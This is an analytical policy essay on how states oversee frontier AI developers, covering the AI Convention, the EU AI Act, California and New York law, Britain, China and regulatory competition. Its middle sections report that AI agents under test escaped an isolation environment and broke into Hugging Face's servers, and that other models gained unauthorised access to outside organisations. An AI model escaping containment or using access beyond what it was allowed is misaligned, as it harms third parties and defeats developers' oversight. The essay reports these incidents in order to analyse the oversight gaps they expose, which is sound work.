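The Council of Europe already uses independent experts to check whether states comply with several of its treaties. For example, the Istanbul Convention of 2011, on violence against women and domestic violence, has an expert group of up to 15 members called GREVIO. The group sends each state a questionnaire, takes evidence from women's organisations, visits the country and publishes a report. A separate committee of government representatives can then adopt recommendations based on the report.

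In September 2026 GREVIO, the independent expert body that monitors the Istanbul Convention, published its first evaluation of Ukraine, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures" for AI companies, and if it ratifies the AI Convention, its own government will write the first report on those measures.

Rape law gives the best evidence of whether such reports matter. Article 36 of the Istanbul Convention requires states to criminalise sexual acts without consent, but lets them choose the wording. In 2017 GREVIO advised Denmark to base its rape law on consent instead of on violence, threats or the victim's inability to resist. Denmark changed the law in December 2020. GREVIO gave Finland similar advice in 2019, and Finland's new law took effect in 2023. France, which GREVIO also evaluated in 2019, wrote consent into its definition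 of rape only in November 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this GREVIO caused. Sweden adopted a consent law in 2018, before GREVIO published its report on the country. Amnesty International and survivors campaigned for the Danish change, and the French law followed the trial of Dominique Pelicot and dozens of other men, which changed the public debate. The reports' most likely effect was to give campaigners and members of parliament an official statement that the existing law fell short. That influence depends on people at home wanting the change, and few voters follow what AI companies do with unreleased models.

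The other lesson from GREVIO is that states could choose the wording of their laws because the treaty fixed what those laws had to achieve. The experts could read a criminal code and say whether it covered every sexual act without consent. An expert group under the AI Convention would have to apply phrases such as "appropriate measures", and a government could answer that it considered its measures appropriate.

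### Governments or independent experts

The strongest argument for review by other governments is that it helps the treaty attract and keep members. The negotiators had already weakened the treaty to win signatures outside Europe, and a tribunal would have made those signatures even less likely. Membership remains a practical concern because Canada and Israel told the custodian committee in April 2026 that they were working towards ratification. Under Article 35, a Party can also leave with roughly three months' notice.

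Governments can also learn from one another. Few have experience inspecting a frontier developer, and officials may speak more frankly about failures to colleagues who face the same problems. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director whom Ævarsdóttir quotes, credits the committees under the Council's data protection and cybercrime treaties with turning those treaties into global benchmarks. Both committees consist mainly of representatives of the Parties, and the United States is a full member of the cybercrime committee.

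That record is encouraging, but the cybercrime committee deals with specific duties, and its members need each other's help to catch criminals. If a state fails to preserve evidence, it soon hears from the foreign police who asked for it. Failing to supervise an AI developer may draw no complaint until something goes wrong, and the governments reviewing the state may want the same developer to invest in their own countries. Peer review also depends on attendance. In November 2025 the United States did not appear for its own review at the UN Human Rights Council, where governments examine one another's records.

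The fear that experts will drive states out of a treaty has less support. Türkiye left the Istanbul Convention in 2021, but its government objected to what it saw as the treaty's use to normalise homosexuality, and would probably have objected without GREVIO, the treaty's expert monitoring group. Finding independent experts on AI is difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to. But a committee that reviews states would not need many people with that knowledge. A competent lawyer can tell from the statute book and a few interviews whether a law binds developers, whether an inspector can demand documents and whether a breach leads to a penalty.

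GREVIO's division of labour is therefore the better model for host states. Experts establish the facts and publish them, and governments decide what to recommend. Adopting this model would not require amending the AI Convention, because Article 23(6) lets the Conference propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of bringing in expertise, and the rules of procedure could require Parties to answer an expert report. The main obstacle is that the rules need consensus, so all the governments under review would have to agree. None of the 19 items on the custodian committee's April 2026 agenda was about the Conference's rules.

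## Competition between states and the weakening of national rules

Because the AI Convention leaves oversight mostly to its Parties, a frontier developer's duties depend on national and EU law. A government writing those laws has to consider that a strict rule might send investment to a country with a weaker one.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has the strictest rules in force. Its AI Act puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

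The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to a model, require measures to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidance says the Office can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

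A model on sale in the EU therefore passes all three parts of the test for effective oversight, though it is less certain how well the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the unit for systemic-risk models small and cites a proposal by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should learn to verify them.

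### The July break-ins and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Officials quoted in a report carried by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before disclosing it publicly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

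By 1 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

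The main legal obstacle is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. This view has some support in the Act, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat everything a company builds from one large training run as the same model.

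If the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission has a reasonable case. If they ran on a new model the company had never sold, the exemption seems to cover them. The outcome will largely determine whether the EU can supervise models before release at all.

### What the EU has postponed

The EU loosened another part of the AI Act in the same summer. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

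The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The EU's rules therefore became stricter for frontier developers in August, when enforcement began. But the EU declared that it would apply the AI Convention to companies through the AI Act, so postponing a duty in the Act also postpones part of what the EU promised under the treaty.

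### California and New York

Most leading American developers are based in California, whose governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a different safety bill the year before (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Penalties reach $1 million per violation (Jenner & Block, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

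SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, so it is broader than the EU's law in one respect. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the law gives no agency the power to test a model or inspect a developer's computers. Developers also do not have to report every serious event, because most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that hurt nobody would count only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

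California therefore passes the first and third parts of the test but is weak on the second. Its attorney general can use general powers to subpoena documents, but a developer that resists can delay an inquiry for months. Enforcement under SB 53 has been slow to start. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching the law when it released a coding model, and that OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

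New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will assess them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could make New York stronger than California on the second part of the test, although New York, like California, will depend largely on what developers disclose.

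### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

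Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

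The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither was written for AI, but both apply to conduct during testing, where the EU's research exemption causes much difficulty. General law can therefore supply the binding duty that the test requires, but that duty is vague and enforced late. OpenAI could not have learned from a public nuisance statute how to isolate an agent, and California acted only after the damage.

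The suit also illustrates the weakness in the second part of the test. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In August a coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). If Bonta is right, officials in OpenAI's home state were still struggling to find out what had happened four months after the break-in.

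### Federal attempts to override state laws

The American federal government has no comparable law on frontier developers, and since 2025 it has tried to stop the states from having their own. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds, but a president cannot repeal a state's law.

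Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so SB 53 would be an obvious target. No such override appears to have become law by early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, maintains that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

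ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states had kept legislating. This is awkward for the AI Convention, because if the United States ratified, it could cite California's law as one of its measures while its federal government was trying to remove that law.

### Britain and China

As of early December 2026, Britain had no statute on frontier developers. In July 2024 the Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies. General laws on data protection and computer misuse apply, but a London developer has no duty to assess a dangerous model, so Britain fails the first part of the test.

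China regulates AI services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the company, make it explain its training data and order it to suspend the service. On paper this passes the test for a released model, since the regulator is independent of the developers, though not of the government. But the duties are mainly meant to control content, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". A state can therefore oversee its developers effectively while making them restrict free expression.

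The measures exempt research that a company has not turned into a public service. The last column of the table shows how each place treats a model that the developer uses only internally.

| Place | Binding duty | Independent check | Consequence | Internal use before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, with access to models | Fines, withdrawal of the model | Disputed |
| California | Yes | Weak, with no power to test models | Up to $1 million per violation | Covered, by the company's own reports |
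| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | A new office, largely reliant on disclosure | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
| United Kingdom | No | Tests by agreement only | None | Not covered |
| China | Yes, mainly on content | Yes, by the government | Suspension of the service | Not covered |

None of the five clearly passes all three parts of the test for internal use.

### Why states might undercut one another

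A government that would like strict rules may still hesitate to adopt them alone. In downward convergence, states move towards the weakest rules among them. A two-state example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen even when both states would prefer strict rules.

Suppose two states each host a frontier developer. A state that regulates its developer strictly makes both states safer, which is worth 3 to each, but it loses 4 through reduced investment and slower progress. If both are strict, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If both are lax, each gets 0. If only one is strict, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, while the lax state gets 3 from the added safety.

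| A state's own result | The other state is strict | The other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 2 | −1 |
| It is lax | 3 | 0 |

Each state gets 1 more from lax rules than from strict ones, whatever the other state does. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 0, although they could have had 2 each. With 46 states, each would get 46 × 3 − 4 = 134 if all chose strict rules, but any one of them would still gain 1 by choosing lax rules.

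International review can change a state's choice by making lax rules risky. Suppose that a state found in breach loses 4, through compensation, embarrassment and forced reform. If the chance of such a finding is *p*, a lax state expects to lose 4*p*. It does better to be strict only if that is more than the 1 it gains from lax rules, so *p* must be above 25%. At 30%, the expected loss is 1.2 and the state regulates. If a wider margin of appreciation cut the chance to 20%, the expected loss would fall to 0.8 and the state would return to lax rules. In this example, a modest change in a court's deference reverses the decision of states near the threshold.

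Delay has a similar effect. If the finding arrives seven years later, about average for the Strasbourg cases described earlier, and the government discounts the cost by about a tenth for each year of delay, the cost of 4 falls to about 2. The chance of a finding would then have to be near one half to deter it. For the United States and China the chance is zero, so a narrower margin would change nothing there.

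### Where the example fits and where it fails

The example predicts that no state would regulate alone, but the EU and California both have, so at least one of its assumptions must not hold for them.

A state may gain more from its own strictness than the example assumes. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, and many of those people live in California. If strictness were worth 5 to the state that adopts it, that state would regulate alone and still gain 1. A nearby accident probably raises a government's estimate of this benefit, so it may do more than any treaty to promote regulation.

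Alternatively, strictness may cost less than 4, depending on what the rule applies to. The AI Act's duties apply to models sold in the EU, so a company cannot escape them by moving its engineers from Paris to Texas. It would have to give up a market of about 450 million people. If that cut the cost of strictness to 2, regulating alone would be worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the EU would do it whatever other states did. A rule on training or internal use is easier to avoid because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so the host state bears the full cost.

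States face the least pressure to undercut each other's rules for models on sale and the most before release, when the AI Convention also leaves its Parties the most freedom. Existing laws broadly fit this pattern. California's law is an exception because it covers internal use, though only lightly.

The example also assumes that states choose only once, but they can respond to each other year after year. Suppose that each state stays strict as long as the other does, and becomes permanently lax if the other becomes lax. A state that becomes lax first gets 3 that year and 0 afterwards, while each state gets 2 every year if both stay strict. Staying strict is then the better choice if next year's result counts for at least a third as much as this year's. Most governments are probably patient enough, but each has to be able to see what the other is doing, and lax supervision of an unreleased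 model is very hard to see from abroad. Reliable reports on what states require of developers could therefore matter even if nobody could punish a state for what they revealed.

### Have governments loosened AI rules to keep up?

Several governments have weakened their AI rules, and some of them gave competition as the reason. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, which had told the Commerce Department to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. The replacement order made American dominance in AI the goal, and his December order against state AI laws described a race with foreign adversaries. Trump's own statements of motive are better evidence than the timing of the changes, but they do not show that competition caused the repeal, because he had promised during the campaign to repeal his predecessor's order and his party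 disliked regulation in general.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that supporters presented the EU's Omnibus as simplification and as protection for Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks that the AI Act overregulates and that the Omnibus only bought time. The official motive fits downward convergence, but the delay also happened because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to those standards, so the EU might have postponed the rules even without foreign competition. The Omnibus also left the rules for frontier models unchanged, which is hard to explain if fear of American competition was the main reason, since American companies lead in that area.

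Britain's case is more suggestive because one government was reportedly reacting to another. In February 2025 *The Guardian*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill to align with the Trump administration. China also softened its rules. The draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text, three months later, asked companies to take measures to improve accuracy and exempted research. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, but officials did not give this as the reason for the changes, so only the timing suggests a link.

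New York shows how hard it can be to tell whether states are weakening or strengthening each other's rules. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's weaker law, SB 53, and praised the result as a common benchmark with California. By her own account, then, New York lowered its proposed standard at least partly to match California's. But she might have vetoed the bill if California had not passed its law, in which case California's example strengthened New York's rules.

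Other fields have better statistics. In a 2013 study of 135 countries over 18 years, the economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that when labour standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. Common pressures, such as a recession, could explain part of it, but the finding suggests that downward convergence in AI is more likely to appear in enforcement than in legislation. A government that wants to attract developers can leave a regulator understaffed or its powers unused without repealing anything.

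### Do developers leave?

States that weaken their rules to compete fear that companies will otherwise move, but there is little evidence that any frontier developer has moved because of AI safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's first safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but the bill failed, so the warning was never tested. California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. This is weak evidence about stricter laws, since SB 53 costs companies with billions of dollars in revenue very little.

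Companies have other ways to respond to regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. In 2024, Meta held back some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there, a decision that did not involve moving any research. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data and then, in April 2026, sued to block Colorado's AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*).

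A company's threat to leave can weaken a bill before it passes, and then nobody learns whether the company meant it. The lack of departures therefore does not prove that governments are free to regulate, but it does mean that a minister who predicts that many companies will leave is relying on a forecast by companies with an interest in making it.

### Rules that spread through markets

Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. In her account, a company adopts EU rules worldwide when the EU market is too large to abandon and making one product is cheaper than making two. Carmakers had earlier responded similarly to California's emission limits.

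Frontier models meet these conditions fairly well once they are on sale. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if it finds a dangerous ability while testing for the AI Office, it knows that the model it sells in Canada and Japan has it too. Christoph notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused and can expect more information requests as a result.

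The EU's influence on company practice and on other countries' laws is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, almost two years before the EU's code was finished, and the code borrowed from existing company practice. The EU's clearest contribution is that a company can no longer drop such a framework without legal risk. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing. It passed soon after the EU's law, and the similarity may reflect the EU's influence or simply a shared problem.

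EU law influences how companies act elsewhere only under certain conditions. It gives a company no reason to treat an internal model in California like one sold in Paris, because the company can easily separate the two. A company can also split its market by withholding a model from the EU, as Meta did.

Article 22 of the AI Convention permits stricter rules but does little to encourage states to adopt them. It prevents anyone from using the treaty as a ceiling on national rules, which the American override would be, but it does not change the incentives in the two-state example. A state that was afraid to regulate alone before joining would have the same reason for fear afterwards. Article 22 mainly protects governments that have already decided to act, and it gives them an answer to companies that cite the treaty as the agreed international standard.

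### What a judgment does in other states

The best evidence that an international body can raise standards in many states is Helfer and Voeten's 2014 finding that European Court of Human Rights judgments on gay rights lead other countries to change their policies. Attitudes were changing across Europe anyway, so reforms after a judgment might have happened without it. Helfer and Voeten therefore matched the Court's rulings on gay and transgender people with the laws of every Council of Europe member. They then compared these with policies on which the Court had not ruled, to estimate roughly what the general trend would have produced.

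A Strasbourg judgment had an especially large effect on other countries where the public was least accepting of gay people, provided that national courts could use the ruling to strike down a law or that the government was not hostile to equality. This is evidence of causation, unlike most of the evidence about AI rules. But it is observational, and the Court may have chosen to rule on issues that were ready for reform.

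In the two-state example, a judgment against one state raises the chance of a breach finding against each of the other member states. A ruling that Britain had failed to supervise a London developer might raise a French minister's estimate of that chance for France from 10% to 30%, past the 25% threshold. If the Court instead upheld Britain's reliance on voluntary testing under a wide margin of appreciation, every government that had done as little would feel safer.

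There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI. First, a state does not lose investment by decriminalising gay sex, even if its neighbours refuse to follow, but a government that obeys a ruling on frontier developers may think it is giving an advantage to one that does not. A British government that lost in Strasbourg would surely point out that the United States and China were under no such pressure. Second, the reforms that Helfer and Voeten studied needed little more than a change in the law, whereas supervising a developer takes money and scarce experts every year, and a state can comply on paper while giving its regulator too little of either.

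## Which matters can be left to states and which need a common minimum

States can comply with a treaty only on paper, as they can with a judgment, so a common minimum has to be definite enough for an outsider to see whether a state meets it. Every matter the treaty fixes also gives some government another reason not to join. A common minimum is worth that drawback where leaving a decision to states would let one comply fully even though no developer on its territory passes the three-part test.

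The table applies that rule to six decisions.

| Decision | What fails if the treaty leaves it open | Common minimum | Left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers the rules cover | All three parts of the test | Every developer at or near the frontier, by more than one measure | Whether to cover smaller developers |
| Whether training and internal use count | All three parts, until release | Duties that begin with internal use, and a lighter duty during training | Whether to license training |
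| Who checks | The independent check | Independence and a right of access | Which agency does the work |
| What developers report after an incident | The independent check, because the checker learns too late | A definition that includes near misses, and a deadline | Whether to publish reports |
| When national security excuses a state | Whatever the state chooses to suspend | Written reasons, and confirmation by an independent body | What stays secret |
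| Which technical methods and institutions to use | Nothing, if the other five are settled | Publication of the methods chosen | Almost everything else |

### Which developers the rules cover

Governments have sound reasons to want their own definition of a frontier developer. Malta has no such developers and hardly needs a definition, and one written in 2027 will describe the models of that year and may not fit later ones. But a host state that controls the definition can write it so that no company on its territory qualifies, which would leave regulators with no duties to check or breaches to penalise.

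Legislators usually draw the line by the amount of computing used in training, but recent figures suggest that a treaty should not depend on one such number. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26, including later fine-tuning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26, and often far less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figure includes everything SB 53 counts, California does not treat them as frontier models.

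The EU's approach is safer because its computing threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. A treaty could do the same. It could also set its scope by company instead of by model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, for instance by how much a company spends on AI research. A company can keep one model under a computing limit more easily than it can hide billions of dollars of spending.

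### Training and internal use

Developers train many experimental models that they later abandon, and an inspector at every run would slow harmless research. The host state would also bear the whole cost. These are fair objections to regulating all training, but weaker objections to regulating the internal use of a finished model.

A law that applies only once a model is released would not cover the unreleased models that companies use internally, including to build later models. The charts that Anthropic published in December include three such models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. According to a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI valued its research agents' use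 in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity.

A common minimum could apply once employees outside the team that trained a model begin to use it. During training, the developer would only have to tell the regulator that a large run was under way and protect the parameters from theft. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company wait a set number of days after training before using a frontier-advancing model for AI research. A regulator could use those days to examine the model, whereas a duty to "assess" with no waiting period gives it no time to do so.

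### Who checks

A treaty can let each state choose which institution inspects AI developers. Some countries give inspection to ministries and others to separate agencies, and few have the specialists for either. Prescribing one institution would conflict with national constitutions for little gain. But the treaty must require that the inspecting body be independent of the developer and of ministers who promote the industry, and that it have access to unreleased models and the records about them. The AI Convention does not firmly require either, so a state could comply by appointing a body that relies only on companies' public statements.

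Access is the harder of the two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Embedded evaluators would show a regulator much more than documents can, but a company can send away evaluators it has only invited, so the law would have to protect their position.

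Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all the computing it uses, sorted by purpose, including internal use. They concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Even an imperfect log would let an inspector without a testing laboratory notice that a company had moved most of its computers to a model it had never mentioned.

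Small states could also borrow expertise. Britain has offered other countries the use of its AI Security Institute, though they might want a second assessment from elsewhere if the model is British.

### Incident reports

Reporting is probably the easiest matter on which to set a common minimum, because states have already agreed to it in a dangerous industry. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to tell others at once about an accident that may affect them. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined. The duty was easy to accept because it was narrow and definite and carried no penalties.

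A government might prefer to set its own reporting rules because a low threshold would overwhelm its regulator with trivial reports, and a careless report could help attackers. But if companies or their host states choose what to report, the body checking them depends on them for its information. Under SB 53, a break-in that hurts nobody usually does not count as a reportable incident. A common minimum should cover near misses, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and should require the host state to inform other states at risk.

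The exact reporting deadline matters less, and either 24 or 72 hours would do. New York will allow 72 hours, while a British cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### National security

No major power would join a treaty that required it to let foreign officials watch its intelligence agencies use a model. But if a state alone decides what counts as security, it can call a commercial developer's work secret and suspend all three parts of the test for that work.

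Older treaties regulate how a state claims an exception. Under Article 15 of the ECHR, a state that suspends certain rights in an emergency must tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it has done and why. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds the United States, China and Russia, lets any party demand an inspection of a site in another party's territory. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but must then try to show in some other way that it is complying. No party has ever demanded such an inspection, so the procedure's value is untested.

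For frontier AI, a modest common minimum would not cover military systems. If a state claimed the exemption for a commercial developer, an independent domestic body with security clearance would have to confirm that the claim was genuine, and the state would notify the Conference of the Parties of the claim. The developer would still have a duty, and someone would still check that it complied, though no one abroad would see the results.

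### Technical methods and institutions

The case for national discretion is much stronger than the case for a common minimum when it comes to the choice of safety methods. In its letter, the AI Security Institute said there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". A treaty that prescribed one of these methods would bind every Party to a technique specialists already distrust. States that try different tests may also learn from one another which ones work.

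A government could abuse this freedom by choosing tests that every model passes. Publishing the tests and the reasons for choosing them would let other governments and researchers point this out, but it would not force the government to change the tests.

### Designs for a floor

EU directives are the most familiar example of rules that bind states to a result but let them choose the form and methods. The EU's Court of Justice can rule that a state has failed to achieve the result. The Strasbourg Court made a similar division between aims and means in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. This design works if an outsider can tell whether a state has achieved the result, which is easy for a limit on nitrates in drinking water but hard for "adequate safety" in an AI model.

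A short list of minimum steps avoids that difficulty, because a lawyer can establish whether a state has taken each one. Amodei's list for American legislation has five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. But a state can take every step on such a list badly. Aims and steps therefore work better together, with reviewers interpreting the steps in light of the aims.

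Another design lets states depart from a common standard if they explain why. When the European Banking Authority issues a guideline, each national supervisor has two months to say whether it will comply and, if not, why. Civil aviation has a looser rule: states notify the UN's aviation agency of any difference between their rules and the international standard. A government that must write down its reasons has to consider the matter, and many have never done so for unreleased models. But under the AI Convention nobody could reject a poor reason, so this design is too weak for the first three decisions in the table and suits the last.

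Trade agreements often forbid states to lower their labour or environmental protection to attract business. Such clauses target downward convergence directly but are hard to enforce. In 2017 an arbitration panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce labour rulings at several workplaces, but still found for Guatemala because the United States had not proved a sustained failure that affected trade. For frontier AI, the larger defect is that these clauses do not constrain a state that has no rules to lower. Britain could not breach such a clause today, whereas the EU might have breached one by postponing its high-risk rules when the technical standards were late.

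A government can also treat a floor as the most that anyone may require. Amodei wants any American federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with the states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

The most promising design gives wider discretion only to states that accept outside inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar for nuclear material, making fewer routine inspections in a country that has accepted broader access and satisfied the agency that all its material is in peaceful use. Under an AI treaty, a state that let independent experts question its regulator and visit its developers could choose its own methods, and a state that refused would have to follow a fixed list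 of methods. This resembles the Strasbourg Court's practice of deferring to parliaments that have considered an issue carefully, but adds a check by outside experts. A powerful state could still refuse the inspection and then fail to follow the list.

### The Manchester Compact

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that comes close to a list of aims. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office names four guardrails:

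- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Under the three-part test, the Compact has an independent check but no binding duty or consequence. G20 agreements are normally political promises. The Compact's advantage is that the United States, China, Britain and France all belong to the G20. If the G20 agreed what independent experts must be able to see, the Parties to the AI Convention could adopt the same wording as their reading of "appropriate measures", which would give the promise some legal weight.

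The plan also has a drawback at home. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Until then, Britain will still fail the first part of the test. If other host states also waited, each could cite the others' inaction as its reason.

### Limits on capability and how to measure them

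On the same day as Burnham's speech, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that rules must be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind, as in the two-state example. It says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal as it stands meets no part of the test.

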